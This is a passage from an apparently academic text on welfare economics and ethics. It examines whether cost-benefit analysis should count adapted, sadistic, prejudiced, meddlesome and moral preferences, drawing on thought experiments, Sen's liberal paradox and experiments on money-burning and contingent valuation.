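Patients rate life on dialysis more highly than healthy people do. Using patients' ratings therefore raises the estimated value of dialysis, which keeps them alive, and lowers that of a cure, which has less room to improve their lives. Healthy people's ratings have the opposite effect, so neither group's ratings are more generous to both treatments.

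If the health service used recorded moods instead, a cure for kidney failure would seem to be worth very little, because dialysis patients' moods are similar to healthy people's. But in studies that Loewenstein and Ubel describe, many dialysis patients would have given up more than half of their remaining years to have working kidneys. Colostomy patients, whose moods were also similar to healthy people's, were asked to imagine having 120 months to live, and the median patient would have given up 18 of them for normal bowel function. Unlike the fox, these patients still wanted what they couldn't have, even though their moods had adapted.

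The dialysis patients may have been willing to give up so much because they overestimated how happy good health would make them, but other experiments suggest that this is not the whole explanation. Researchers asked people to think about how their feelings about past events had faded. This raised their estimates of the quality of life with paraplegia or an amputated leg. In a later experiment, however, the same exercise had no significant effect on how many years of life participants would give up, or how great a risk of death they would accept, to avoid a disability. Loewenstein and Ubel conclude that people care about more than mood, including the range of things they are able to do.

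They recommend asking a random sample of the public to deliberate after learning what patients' lives are like. This is better than using the public's first guesses, though they admit that nobody has found a way to make a person without a colostomy appreciate what having one is like. It therefore makes sense to take the facts about daily life from patients, and to give their trade-offs considerable weight, since most of them remember being healthy. Healthy people predicted patients' moods badly, which supports part of Barnes's warning. The results don't show that every disabled person would want a cure, and someone who says she would refuse one gives different evidence from a patient who would trade years of life for it.

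### Widening options and overruling choices

The kiln could widen Jayamma's options by training women for better jobs while leaving her free to go on carrying bricks. The state could instead forbid women to carry bricks, on the ground that the work is bad for them, which would overrule her choice. If she had no other way to earn a living, the ban would also leave her with fewer options.

Most theories of welfare support widening people's options. Objectivists can say that it gives people more autonomy and a better chance of knowledge and accomplishment. Hedonists will favor it if people are likely to enjoy what they choose. Preference theorists can count the desires a person would come to have, so training could be good for Jayamma even if she does not want it yet. On an informed-preference account, trying the better job would also help her find out what she wants. Support is weakest on an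 account that counts only her actual desires, because an option she never comes to want does not benefit her, and one that raises her hopes and then disappoints her could leave her worse off.

It is much harder to justify overruling her. A preference account would justify it only if her choice frustrated more important desires of her own, and an informed-preference account only if she would want something else once she understood the alternatives. A hedonist would need to expect the ban to make her happier. Objectivists have the most direct argument, since they can say she is missing something good however contented she is. But most of them also count autonomy as a good, and if Terlazzo is right, forcing people to change late in life may harm them more than it helps.

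Clean-air policies do not fit neatly into either group, because nobody can provide clean air only to the people who want it. Sunstein (2026), in *Miswanting*, suggests that people may be willing to pay little for cleaner air simply because they are used to dirty air. He regards adaptation as in some ways the deepest problem with willingness to pay, and thinks that when it occurs, governments should look directly at what would improve people's lives. Residents give nothing up if other taxpayers pay for the cleaner air, but if the government raises their electricity bills to pay for it, it overrules their judgment about how to spend their own money. They may have given a low figure because they needed the money for food, not because they were used to dirty air.

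## Sadistic, spiteful and prejudiced preferences

Jayamma's lowered expectations mainly affected her, but other preferences are objectionable because satisfying them would harm someone else. Sadists enjoy other people's pain, spiteful people will accept a loss to make others worse off, and prejudiced people want to keep members of some group away or see them do badly. A government that adds up everyone's preferences has to decide whether to include these.

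Philosophers often discuss the problem by imagining a crowd of a thousand people who would enjoy watching someone torture a man. Suppose he would lose 500 units of welfare and each spectator would gain 1. The net gain is 1,000 − 500 = 500 units, so a utilitarian who counts everything must conclude that the torture makes the world better. Nearly everyone rejects this conclusion. One can do so either by denying that the spectators gain anything or by refusing to count what they gain.

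### Whether the sadist benefits

Most theories of welfare imply that the spectators gain. According to hedonists, they gain because they enjoy themselves. On an account based on actual preferences, they gain because they want to see the man suffer and they get to see it, although a spectator who hates himself afterwards may lose more than he gained. Better information might put off someone who had never imagined what torture is like, but a committed sadist already knows how much it hurts and wants to watch for that reason.

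Spite can differ from sadism in that it brings no pleasure. A man might spend all his savings on ruining a rival and not enjoy it. On Heathwood's way of adding up desires, he satisfies one strong desire and frustrates many others, so he may well be worse off. On Barrett's account, he gains nothing unless he wanted the rival's ruin for his own sake, and perhaps he only wanted the rival to suffer.

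Objectivists disagree about whether the sadistic spectators benefit. If an objectivist's list of goods includes pleasure, the spectators gain at least that, though a list like Fletcher's, which also includes virtue, may imply that their cruelty makes their lives worse in one way. The philosopher Robert Adams held that a good life consists of enjoying excellent things, a strict hybrid view on which the spectators gain nothing. Fred Feldman showed that even a hedonist could say something similar by adjusting the value of each pleasure according to whether its object deserves to be enjoyed.

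Law (2008), in *Evil Pleasure is Good for You!*, replied that these philosophers confuse a good life with something that makes a life slightly better. If Smith enjoys throwing a ball of paper into a bin, and Jones has an identical life without that small pleasure, Smith is very slightly better off, even if a life spent throwing paper would not be a good one.

Law then imagined three people near a public torture, whom we can call Helen, Victor and Karl. Helen sees it and is sickened. Victor is a sadist and enjoys it. Karl is just as sadistic but walks past without noticing. Law was willing to accept that Helen is the best off, because a kind person can enjoy many things that a cruel one can't. But he thought that Karl must be worse off than Victor, since Karl has all the disadvantages of being a sadist and misses the pleasure. To rule out the reply that watching is bad for Victor because it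 makes him even more cruel, Law supposed that both men are already as cruel as they can be.

That answer does not address the view, which Thomas Hurka defended in his later work on virtue, that loving something bad for its own sake is also bad. On this view, Victor's pleasure is good as a pleasure, but his delight in someone's agony is bad, and this badness can outweigh the pleasure. Karl has the same character but does not actually delight in anything, so Victor's evening can contain something bad that Karl's lacks, even if neither man's character changes.

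Hurka claims that delighting in agony is bad, but this doesn't have to mean that it is bad for Victor. Sending Victor home before the torture started would make his evening worse for him, which is hard to explain if he had nothing to lose. Law is probably right that Victor benefits, and Hurka's view is more useful as a reason not to welcome the benefit.

| Account | Does a spectator benefit? | If nothing is excluded, does this favor the torture? |
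|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Yes | Yes |
| Actual preferences | Yes, unless watching frustrates stronger desires | Yes, if he benefits |
| Informed preferences | Yes, if he would still want it knowing the facts | Yes, if he benefits |
| List that includes pleasure | Yes, though he may lose something else on the list | Yes, unless that loss is larger |
| Adams's view | No | No |
| Hurka's view | He may, since the pleasure is good in itself | No, if the badness of his delight outweighs it |

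### Whether the benefit counts

Another of Law's cases makes the second question easier to isolate. A superhero fights crime and never hurts criminals more than he has to, but he enjoys hurting them. Law compares his world with one where an equally effective superhero doesn't enjoy it. The criminals suffer equally in both. If the pleasure counts fully, the sadist's world is better, which Law finds counterintuitive. If it counts for nothing, the worlds are equally good. If it counts against the outcome, as Hurka's view allows, the sadist's world is worse.

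A utilitarian who counts every pleasure can reply that sadistic pleasure almost never outweighs the suffering it requires. Torture is so terrible that only an enormous crowd could enjoy it enough to outweigh the victim's pain, and the fear and disgust of other people would count against it too. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart imagined a universe whose only inhabitant is a deluded sadist who delights in the torments of people who don't exist. Smart thought this universe was better than one whose only inhabitant was equally deluded but grieved over the imaginary torments. If he was right, we object to sadistic pleasure because of what it usually leads to.

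Law does not think the rarity of sadists answers the objection, because their number was never the main problem. On the view that counts every preference, each extra spectator makes the torture a little less wrong, even if there are only three of them. It seems wrong to count their enjoyment at all. The political philosopher Goodin, in *Utilitarianism as a public philosophy*, also thought it inadequate to rely on vicious preferences being uncommon.

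The reply from numbers is also much weaker for prejudice than for torture, because large majorities that mildly dislike a small minority are not rare. Suppose that a million people would each pay $2 to keep 500 refugee families out of their city, and that each family would lose $3,000 by living elsewhere. The majority would pay $2 million in total, and the families would lose $1.5 million. If the council counts every preference, it will keep the families out, even though each resident cares only slightly about the matter.

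### What information does to a prejudice

Some prejudices depend on false beliefs. Suppose a landlord would accept $100 a month less in rent to avoid tenants from a certain ethnic group. He would give up $80 because he thinks they pay late, and $20 because he doesn't like them. He then sees reliable records showing that they pay on time. If he believes the records, only the $20 remains. An agency using informed preferences would therefore leave out most of his prejudice without judging it morally.

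The remaining $20 doesn't rest on a mistake about rent. In 1957 the economist Gary Becker treated this kind of prejudice as a taste that people will give up money to satisfy. In practice the $20 may be hard to separate from the $80, since a landlord may believe bad things about a group's members because he dislikes them. If he responds to the records by deciding that these tenants must be noisy, more records probably won't help.

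Geoffrey Scarre argued that even the remaining dislike rests on a mistake. He thought that people need self-respect to live well and can't have it without respecting others. He argued that a racist who feels no shame about mistreating people of other races would discover more rewarding ways of relating to them if he could imagine their lives from the inside. Law accepted this but pointed out that it doesn't follow that the racist gains nothing now. A man can take pride in being an honest trader and a good father while treating strangers abominably.

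A landlord can also discriminate without malice or error. The records may show that members of the group do pay late more often, because they tend to have less secure jobs, and he may simply want his rent on time. His preference passes any test of information, and satisfying it benefits him. An applicant who has never missed a payment can still complain that he is judging her by what other people have done. Her complaint is about fairness, and it doesn't depend on how his preference affects his welfare.

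### Removing malice, or everything about other people

Harsanyi would not have counted the crowd's wishes. In his essay in Sen and Williams's collection, he wanted to exclude "all clearly antisocial preferences, such as sadism, envy, resentment, and malice", even when they were a person's true preferences. He thought utilitarians care about other people's preferences out of goodwill and sympathy, and goodwill towards one person can't oblige anyone to help him hurt another out of malice. He still considered the sadist a member of the moral community, but excluded the part of his personality that harbors these feelings.

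This ground fits sadism well but fits the other items on the list less well, especially resentment. A woman who resents her brother's attacker may want the attacker to go to prison, and her wish doesn't seem to deserve the same treatment as a sadist's. Someone who envies a colleague's bonus may also believe, correctly, that the boss gave it out of friendship. Harsanyi admitted that he had no formal criterion for drawing the line. He mentioned that the German philosopher Leonard Nelson had similarly distinguished legitimate from illegitimate interests, also without saying how to tell them apart.

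Ronald Dworkin proposed a rule that depends less on judging people's motives. He distinguished personal preferences, about what someone gets or does herself, from external preferences, about what other people get or do. He thought a utilitarian calculation treats people as equals only if it leaves out all external preferences, including kind ones. Suppose a town is choosing between a swimming pool and a theater. Forty people want to swim, fifty want to see plays, and twenty who never swim support the pool because they admire athletes. The pool wins by 60 to 50. Dworkin objected that this is a form of double counting, because each swimmer benefits from other people's preferences about him as well as his own preference.

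The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that nobody is counted twice, since each of the sixty people who prefer the pool counts once. Leaving out the twenty admirers would mean not counting them at all. Hart also thought that Dworkin had misidentified what is wrong when a majority takes away a minority's freedom. Such freedoms are too important to depend on a count of preferences, whether personal or external. If a majority wanted to close a small religious group's only chapel to make room for parking, the majority's preferences would be entirely personal, but the group would still have a complaint.

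Hart seems right about the arithmetic. Sartorius (1981) made a related criticism in *Dworkin on Rights and Utilitarianism*, that Dworkin stayed too close to utilitarianism to take rights as seriously as he should. Dworkin's rule would remove the crowd's wish to see the man suffer and the million residents' wish to keep the refugees out. It would also remove many unobjectionable preferences, such as a grandmother's wish that her grandchildren have a good school and a voter's wish to save a forest she will never visit. And it could miss some prejudice, because a student who wants only white classmates can describe this as a preference about his own education.

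Yew-Kwang Ng's rule is also meant to avoid double counting. In *Utility, informed preference, or happiness*, Ng separates the happiness a person feels when others do well from a concern for them that goes beyond any feeling. Suppose a girl recovers from an illness and gains 10 units of happiness. Her father becomes happier by 3, and he also has a concern for her, worth another 4, that doesn't affect his happiness. Ng would count 10 + 3 = 13 and leave out the 4, because it is a concern for the girl's welfare, which is already included in the 10.

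Hart's reply to Dworkin doesn't refute this, because Ng is adding up happiness and the father's 4 units contain no happiness. Ng was writing about altruism, but if we apply his rule to malice, it excludes the spite of the man who ruined his rival without enjoying it and still counts the pleasure of the thousand sadistic spectators, because they feel it.

### Harry, Draco and the cake

All these rules would be easier to defend if they could exclude malice and keep altruism without first judging one bad and the other good. Bierbrauer's *Harry Potter and the Welfare of the Willfully Blinded* gives an example that shows why this is difficult. Albus has to divide a cake between Harry, who is glad when Draco gets some, and Draco, who is envious when Harry does. Albus wants to maximize the sum of their utilities.

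We can work this out with a simple formula. Let *h* and *d* be Harry's and Draco's shares, with *h* + *d* = 1, and suppose that

Harry's utility = √*h* + *a*√*d*

Draco's utility = √*d* − *e*√*h*

Here *a* measures Harry's altruism and *e* measures Draco's envy. The square roots mean that each extra slice adds less than the one before. The sum is (1 − *e*)√*h* + (1 + *a*)√*d*, and it is largest when

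*d*/*h* = [(1 + *a*)/(1 − *e*)]²

If *a* and *e* are both 0.2, the results are as follows:

| What Albus counts | Harry's share | Draco's share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Everything | 31% | 69% |
| Everything except envy | 41% | 59% |
| Everything except altruism | 39% | 61% |
| Only what each gets from his own cake | 50% | 50% |

When Albus counts everything, Harry's kindness and Draco's envy both shift cake from Harry to Draco. Ignoring the envy corrects only about half of this. Harry still gets less than half the cake because he is generous, even though he would give Draco only about 4 per cent if he could choose. Albus divides the cake equally only if he ignores Harry's kindness as well as Draco's envy.

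In the formula, altruism and envy differ only in the sign in front of another person's utility. Dworkin's rule removes both because they concern somebody else, while Ng's rule keeps either one if the person feels it. A rule that removed only the terms with a minus sign sounds purely formal, but it would also remove the wish of the woman who wants her brother's attacker punished. And it would keep the wish of a man who wants to keep women at home because he sincerely thinks they are happier without careers.

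Even where the minus-sign rule gives the right results, it needs a reason why the sign should matter. Harsanyi argues that we should care about people out of sympathy. This is a legitimate moral judgment. As Bierbrauer points out, an economist can't use welfare analysis to decide which preferences the analysis should include.

Leaving preferences out may also give Albus a lower total than counting everything would, just as an insurer loses some profit when the law stops it from charging men and women different premiums. Leaving out altruism can even reverse a policy. In a model that Bierbrauer describes, a subsidy for bequests makes sense because a bequest benefits both the child who receives it and the parent who cares about the child. An economist who ignored the parent's altruism would lose this argument for the subsidy.

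### Filtering preferences or filtering decisions

Constitutional rights usually leave everyone's preferences in the calculation but prevent the government from acting on some of its results. Goodin calls this an output filter and calls the removal of preferences beforehand an input filter. Dworkin himself relied on output filters in practice. He thought telling legislators to ignore their constituents' external preferences would be futile, so he supported rights against the kinds of decisions those preferences were likely to produce.

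In a town where most people hate a small minority, the minority's right to live there would stop the council from expelling them. But the majority could still vote to put a waste incinerator next to the minority's homes, and hatred could decide the vote. An input filter would ignore votes cast out of hatred. A stricter output filter could forbid the council to put the incinerator there, but it would also ignore residents who favored the site because of the wind direction. Goodin noticed both of these difficulties with output filters.

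His main argument for input filters concerns respect. If the council weighs the majority's hatred and then stops because of a constitutional right, it has already treated the hatred as a legitimate consideration. The minority may reasonably feel insulted even though it wins. This is close to Law's objection to counting the sadists' enjoyment.

Goodin also hoped to justify much of this filtering from people's own preferences. Some people wish they didn't have their nastier desires, and officials who ignore those desires give them what they want on reflection. Others might agree to give up their wishes to interfere with their neighbors if the neighbors did the same. These arguments work for people who are ashamed of their desires or who might be victims themselves, but not for a proud bigot in a secure majority. Goodin admitted that we can be quite sure we will never need the forbearance of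 some minorities, and thought that people who tolerate rules protecting those minorities must have accepted a moral principle.

He had a more ingenious argument about sadists. Part of the satisfaction in humiliating a man comes from his dignity as a person, and if the law treated him as an animal, humiliating him would be no more satisfying than kicking a dog. So the sadist's own desire depends on public respect for human dignity, and officials should maintain that respect on his behalf. This may show that a sadist has reason to oppose laws that degrade everybody, but he could consistently want a society that respects everyone's dignity and makes a brief exception for one victim. The sadist might also be satisfied with hurting an animal, in which case his desire wouldn't depend on respect for human dignity.

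Goodin conceded that some malice would survive all of this, especially if people held it on principle. He proposed, among other things, forbidding legislators to give racist reasons in debate, much as the rules of the British House of Commons forbid them to speak disrespectfully of the monarch. A racist majority could still pass the same laws. Goodin accepted that the rule would be little more than a polite fiction, but he thought that people's dignity depends a good deal on such gestures.

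### Prude, Lewd and a novel

Some preferences about other people are merely meddlesome. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, Sen (1970) thought that society should let you sleep on your back or your belly as you like, even if most people want you on your back. He proved that even a very weak version of this freedom can conflict with a preference that everyone shares.

The theorem is about rules that turn individual rankings into a social one. Sen asked for three things:

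- The rule should work for any combination of individual rankings.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the rule should rank it higher. This is a weak form of the Pareto principle.
- At least two people should each have some private matter, meaning a pair of options that the rule ranks as that person does.

No rule that always identifies a best option can meet all three conditions. Sen's example involves two men, Prude and Lewd, and a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, D. H. Lawrence's sexually explicit novel. Prude would like nobody to read it, but he would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would like to read it, but he would get more enjoyment from the thought of Prude having to read it.

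| | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Whether Lewd reads the book or nobody does is Lewd's business. He wants to read it, so his reading it ranks above nobody reading it. Whether Prude reads it or nobody does is Prude's business. He would rather nobody read it, so nobody reading it ranks above his reading it. But both men prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, so by the Pareto principle, Prude reading it ranks above Lewd reading it. The ranking is therefore circular, and whichever option society chooses, another ranks higher.

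An input filter removes the conflict by ignoring each man's preferences about the other's reading. Lewd wants to read the book and Prude doesn't, so Lewd reads it, even though both men would have preferred Prude to read it. Sen and Williams defend giving up the Pareto principle in such cases, because a person's desire about his own reading can matter more morally than a stronger desire about somebody else's. They report that the economist James Mirrlees accepted part of the point and was willing to ignore some of the unhappiness that people could decide not to feel.

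Bierbrauer notes that a liberal prude would not want his annoyance used to interfere with Lewd's reading, so filtering it out respects his wishes. An illiberal prude would object, and the filter would override him. Alternatively, the two men could agree that Prude will read the book if Lewd does not. This respects their freedom as long as both consent, but somebody would have to make sure that Prude kept reading.

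*The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* argues that someone who accepts Philip Pettit's account of freedom can't easily dismiss the problem of meddlesome preferences on the grounds that they are rare. On Pettit's view, a person isn't free if she depends on other people's goodwill. If Lewd can read his book only because his neighbors happen not to mind, he isn't free in Pettit's sense.

### What people pay to make others worse off

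Economists have measured how much people will pay to reduce someone else's income. In *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others’ Incomes?*, Zizzo and Oswald (2001) ran 29 sessions at Warwick University with four people in each, most of them students. Everyone first placed ten rounds of bets. Two of the four received more money to bet with and then a gift, only because their surnames came first in the alphabet. After this stage, these two had about £11 each on average, and the others had about £6.

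Each person could then give up some of their own money to anonymously destroy, or "burn", the others' money. The price varied between sessions from 2 to 25 pence per pound destroyed. Nobody could gain money by burning, and the four made their decisions only once, so anyone who cared only about their own payment would have burned nothing. But 62.5 per cent of the participants burned something, and on average they lost 48.7 per cent of their earnings to it. Raising the price from 2 to 10 pence made little difference to how much they burned.

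Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result. The researchers explained the rules aloud in about half the sessions, and 58 per cent of the people in those sessions who seemed to understand them still burned money. Participants also could not finish with less than nothing, so anyone who expected the others to wipe out her money could burn for free. This might have encouraged burning, but participants who went bankrupt burned only slightly more than the rest, and the difference was not statistically significant.

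The motives are less clear. People burned most from the richest players. Those who received no gift paid attention to whether the others had won their money by betting or been given it, which suggests many were objecting to unfairness. Those who received the gift seem to have expected the others to burn their money and retaliated in advance. Neither motive is the same as wanting someone to suffer. The economist Bryan Caplan wrote on Econlib that he would be more impressed by an experiment in which people spontaneously tried to hurt others.

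In *Fear the Evil Eye*, Zizzo reported a later version in which the computer carried out only one randomly chosen person's decision. This removes most of the reason to retaliate in advance, because if your decision takes effect, nobody else's does. Almost half of the participants still burned money, destroying about 23 per cent of the others' earnings, and three in four behaved as though they wanted to reduce differences in rank. *Egalitarian motives in humans* (2007) describes a game with no cooperation to reward or punish. People paid both to lower and to raise others' incomes, and inequality strongly influenced what they did.

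Games in which players start with equal amounts give better evidence of spite. In the basic "joy of destruction" game described in Edge's *Antisocial Preferences*, two people receive $10 each and can pay $1 to destroy $5 of the other's money. Because they start equal, a person who destroys money can't be trying to correct an inequality, unless she expects her partner to destroy hers. Edge also reports a study of herders in southern Namibia by Sebastian Prediger and colleagues, in which 40 per cent of those from poor rangelands destroyed their partner's money, compared with about 23 per cent of those from better land. Harsh competition for grass may have made some herders from the poor rangelands quicker to treat another person's loss as their own gain.

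The sums in these games are small, and people might never have looked for a chance to destroy money if the games hadn't offered one. The games still make it hard to apply Harsanyi's exclusion to what people will pay. Payment records don't distinguish someone who gives up £1 to destroy £4 of a gift because it was undeserved from someone who does so out of malice. An analyst who excluded both payments as envy would exclude a complaint about fairness as well as spite.

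## Political and moral preferences

People hold many preferences, including complaints about fairness, because they think something is right. Someone may want torture to stop in a distant country, or want a forest she will never visit to survive. These preferences are disinterested, meaning that she holds them on moral or political grounds and not for her own benefit. They may be sincere, well informed and decent, so neither error nor malice is a reason to exclude them. But if cost-benefit analysis is supposed to measure people's welfare, it isn't clear that it should count them.

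### Sympathy and commitment

In 1977 Sen distinguished two ways of caring about other people, sympathy and commitment. *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) quotes his example. If knowing about the torture of others makes you sick, your concern is sympathy, because their suffering directly affects your own welfare. If you don't feel worse off, but you think the torture is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it, your concern is commitment.

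Suppose Elena and Tom each give $100 to a campaign against torture. Elena has been losing sleep over the prisoners, and she sleeps better when the campaign succeeds. Tom sleeps well throughout and gives only because he thinks he should. The campaign's success does Elena some good, while Tom just has $100 less. Their identical payments don't show this difference.

Whether Tom benefits depends partly on the theory of welfare, as in Parfit's case of the stranger who is cured. He does if every satisfied desire counts toward his welfare, but not on Barrett's account, because Tom wanted the torture to stop for the prisoners' sake.

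### Consumers and citizens

The philosopher Mark Sagoff similarly distinguished people's role as consumers, in which they look after their own interests, from their role as citizens, in which they form judgments about the public interest, often after arguing with others. Holland (1995), in *The Assumptions of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, illustrates the difference with speed limits, where the relevant question is how fast people think everyone ought to drive, rather than how fast they like to drive themselves. Someone who enjoys driving at ninety can consistently vote for a limit of sixty.

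Sagoff thought that values, unlike preferences, call for discussion and justification. Nobody has to defend a liking for tea, but if a member of the Church of England says that women should not be priests, other members can ask for his reasons, and he may change his mind. Holland pointed out that it would be strange to settle that question by asking members what they would pay to keep the priesthood male, or to decide whether to abolish hanging by asking people what they would pay to end it. He thought it was just as strange to decide the fate of an ancient forest this way, but that people had started to get used to it.

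Holland also thought Sagoff had drawn the line too sharply. Shoppers may refuse a bar of soap because it contains animal fat, or because the factory is on the wrong side of a religiously divided town. In *Moral Commitments in Cost-Benefit Analysis*, Posner and Sunstein (2017) imagine a shopper called Linda who could buy a phone for $400 but pays $420 for an otherwise identical one made without conflict minerals, which armed groups in and around Congo use to fund themselves. Linda is a consumer, but she pays the extra $20 for a citizen's reason. An analyst therefore can't assume that market choices are self-interested or that moral views appear only in surveys and votes.

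Economists often reply that they use "preference" for anything a person favors, including a moral ideal. Holland accepted that social policy should take account of how people would like the world to be. But he warned against confusing a person's point of view with her interests. If she wants a forest to survive and it does, the world is better from her point of view, but it doesn't follow that she is better off.

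### Sam and the dolphins

Adler and Posner count disinterested preferences as distorted and would leave them out of cost-benefit analysis. In *Regulatory tool*, a 2007 review of their later book in Issues in Science and Technology, Richard Morgenstern applies this to the Alaskan coast. Someone unlikely ever to visit wants the coastline kept pristine, and an Alaskan wants a job in the oil industry. Adler and Posner would probably give more weight to the job, since the Alaskan would gain directly. Morgenstern adds that an environmentalist might give more weight to the coastline.

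Ten years after that review, Posner and Sunstein defended counting many of these preferences. They imagined Sam, who gives $1,000 a year to a charity that protects dolphins from tuna nets and is unhappy when he hears that dolphins have died in them. Posner and Sunstein argued that his unhappiness is a loss of welfare like any other, and that an agency that leaves it out treats it as worthless. They distinguished this loss from the moral importance of the dolphins. If everyone like Sam disappeared, they argued, nobody would pay to save dolphins, but killing them needlessly would still be wrong.

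Like Adler and Posner, Posner and Sunstein would leave out Tom's $100, because he gives money to protect dolphins but loses no welfare when they die. Posner and Sunstein differ mainly in suspecting that most people are more like Elena, and that what people will pay is normally the best available measure of their loss. They offer no evidence of how common each kind of person is.

Even if Sam does suffer, the $1,000 he would pay to save the dolphins may be a bad measure of how much. Suppose he could take a harmless pill that would stop the news from upsetting him without changing his opinions. If he would pay only $50 for the pill, most of the $1,000 must be for the dolphins, not his peace of mind. Counting the whole $1,000 as his loss would overstate that loss about twentyfold. It would also come close to counting the dolphins twice if the agency also valued their deaths separately, although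 Posner and Sunstein deny that their proposal double counts.

Sam's distress also depends on what he hears. A fishing company could spare his feelings as well by hiding the dolphins' deaths as by changing its nets. Posner and Sunstein don't have to recommend secrecy, because they would count the harm to the dolphins separately. But the example makes it hard to believe that Sam's donation is mainly evidence of his feelings.

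American regulators have sometimes counted such payments anyway. When preparing a rule to reduce rape in prisons, they used a survey which found that Americans outside prison would pay over $300,000 to eliminate one case. Posner and Sunstein approve, but insist that the main reason for such a rule is to protect the victims. The survey is useful if officials would otherwise have entered no figure, but it would be worrying if a prisoner's safety came to depend on how much strangers cared about him.

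The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, took a different approach when Congress required it to make companies disclose their use of conflict minerals. It estimated that its rule would cost industry $3 billion to $4 billion at first and $207 million to $609 million a year after that. It said it could not readily quantify the benefits, because nobody could tell whether disclosure would reduce the violence. Posner and Sunstein suggested that it could at least have asked how much Americans would pay for the information. This question is more promising than the one about Sam, since a shopper like Linda can use the information to choose a phone. But the commission could not have learned from the answer whether anyone in Congo would be safer.

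### Distress about how other people live

If Sam's distress counts, so does the distress of people who object on moral grounds to same-sex marriage, contraception, Sunday trading or their neighbors' religion. Many of them would also pay to get their way. Posner and Sunstein list these examples and propose some limits. Agencies may ignore moral commitments, such as a belief in racial segregation, that conflict with the Constitution or existing statutes. People who think the state should interfere only to prevent harm to others can accept the argument about dolphins, because the nets harm the dolphins, but reject it for private conduct.

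These limits are sensible, but they don't follow from the idea that welfare losses matter. Posner and Sunstein concede in a footnote that if people suffer because of other people's marriages, then those marriages do affect others. We can say that a marriage harms nobody else only if we have already decided to ignore this kind of moral distress. The same difficulty came up with malice.

Some people are also pleased or dismayed simply because a new regulation exists. Posner and Sunstein think it would be foolish to count these reactions, partly because nobody could measure them reliably and they might cancel out. Kaplow and Shavell, by contrast, would let moral beliefs about the legal system influence policy in the same way as a taste for art, nature or fine wine, according to Hoffman and O'Shea's *Can Law and Economics Be Both Practical and Principled?* (2002). An analyst who counts every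 preference would also have to count objections to economic analysis itself. Hoffman and O'Shea point to psychological research suggesting that people sometimes prefer legal decisions not to be made on an economic basis.

### A loss, a donation or a vote

Existence value is economists' term for the value people place on something's continued existence, apart from any use they make of it. In 1989 a federal appeals court ruled that the US Department of the Interior, when assessing environmental damage, could not ignore what people would pay to preserve pristine areas and the animals in them. Analysts usually estimate these amounts by asking people hypothetical questions, a method called contingent valuation.

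In one study that Holland describes, people said they would pay an average of $89 to help keep the number of African elephants at its current level. The researcher multiplied this by the 250,000 to 300,000 people who go on safari each year and arrived at a value of about $25 million. Most people who care about elephants never go on safari, and counting them too would have produced a far larger figure.

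Whether it makes sense to add up the answers also depends on what the $89 measures. If it is how much worse off each person would be with fewer elephants, adding makes sense. If it is the amount each would donate, the sum estimates how much a fund might raise. Sen (2000), in *The Discipline of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, credits Eric Posner with pointing out that when people offer to pay because of a commitment, rather than because they expect to benefit, the sum of their offers can't easily be read as a total of benefits.

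Sen thought the survey question itself was badly posed. Suppose he says he would pay $20 to save all the creatures killed by the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill off Alaska. Analysts treat this as the price he would pay to undo the damage alone, as though he were buying toothpaste, but he would know that $20 could not do this. The question is more naturally read as a request to contribute, in which case his answer should depend on what others will give. He might contribute only if they do, or keep his money because they are already giving enough. Sen wanted surveys to describe the real alternatives, including what everyone else would pay.

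A survey that did this would come close to holding a vote, and a vote can give a different result from adding up payments. Suppose that 100 residents could protect a marsh for $2,000, which they would raise through a tax of $20 each, and that people vote for the tax if they would pay at least that much:

| What residents would pay | Total | Cost-benefit result | Vote |
|---|---:|---|---|
| 60 would pay $22 and 40 nothing | $1,320 | Don't protect it | Passes 60 to 40 |
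| 40 would pay $60 and 60 would pay $5 | $2,700 | Protect it | Fails 40 to 60 |

There is a good case for adding up the payments if the residents are reporting what they stand to gain, because a vote ignores how much each person would gain. But if they are judging what the town ought to do, a vote seems fairer, since being able to pay more shouldn't give anyone's opinion about the marsh extra weight. Sagoff would add that the residents should discuss the matter before they vote, which a survey of separate households doesn't allow.

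One could look at actual donations instead of asking hypothetical questions. Posner and Sunstein note that Americans give about 2 per cent of national income to charity, which leaves very little for any particular cause. But they think donations probably understate what people are willing to pay. People may doubt that their money will reach the cause, never get around to giving, or be willing to contribute only if many others do too.

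### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

In the early 1990s, William Desvousges and his colleagues asked Americans what they would pay to stop migratory birds from dying in uncovered ponds of waste oil. They told different groups that the plan would save different numbers of birds:

| Birds saved | Average payment |
|---:|---:|
| 2,000 | $80 |
| 20,000 | $78 |
| 200,000 | $88 |

Saving a hundred times as many birds raised the average payment by only 10 per cent. If each payment measured the value of the birds, a bird in the smallest group would be worth about ninety times as much as one in the largest.

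In 1992 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Jack Knetsch had proposed the explanation that people were buying the moral satisfaction of contributing to a good cause, which is much the same for helping 2,000 birds as for helping 200,000. In a telephone survey in Vancouver, they asked some people what they would pay for a broad package of environmental services, and others what they would pay for just one small part of it, equipment and trained staff for rescues after disasters. The average amounts were similar. They also had one group rate how satisfying it would be to contribute to various causes, and these ratings predicted well what another group would pay.

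Holland objected that explanations like this one attribute the problem to the people rather than the method. Perhaps people don't see 2,000 birds as an item with a price, as they might see a pound of butter. He compared them to someone who would pay a million pounds to prevent one hanging but no more to prevent twenty. This person may oppose hanging on principle, so we wouldn't conclude that he only wanted to feel good about himself.

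This is a fair defense of the respondents, but the comparison with hanging is weaker than Holland suggests, because twenty hangings kill nineteen more people than one, and an opponent of hanging ought to care about that too. His defense also doesn't help the agencies. If people are expressing a principle, an official can learn from their answers that they care about birds, but not whether saving 20,000 is worth twice as much as saving 10,000.

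People may also have had a sensible reason for giving similar answers. The researchers also described the deaths as a share of the bird population, and even the largest number was only about 2 per cent of it, so some people may have thought that all three numbers were small. Sen noted that the results would be easier to understand if the birds had belonged to a threatened species, since each plan might then have saved the species, but these birds did not.

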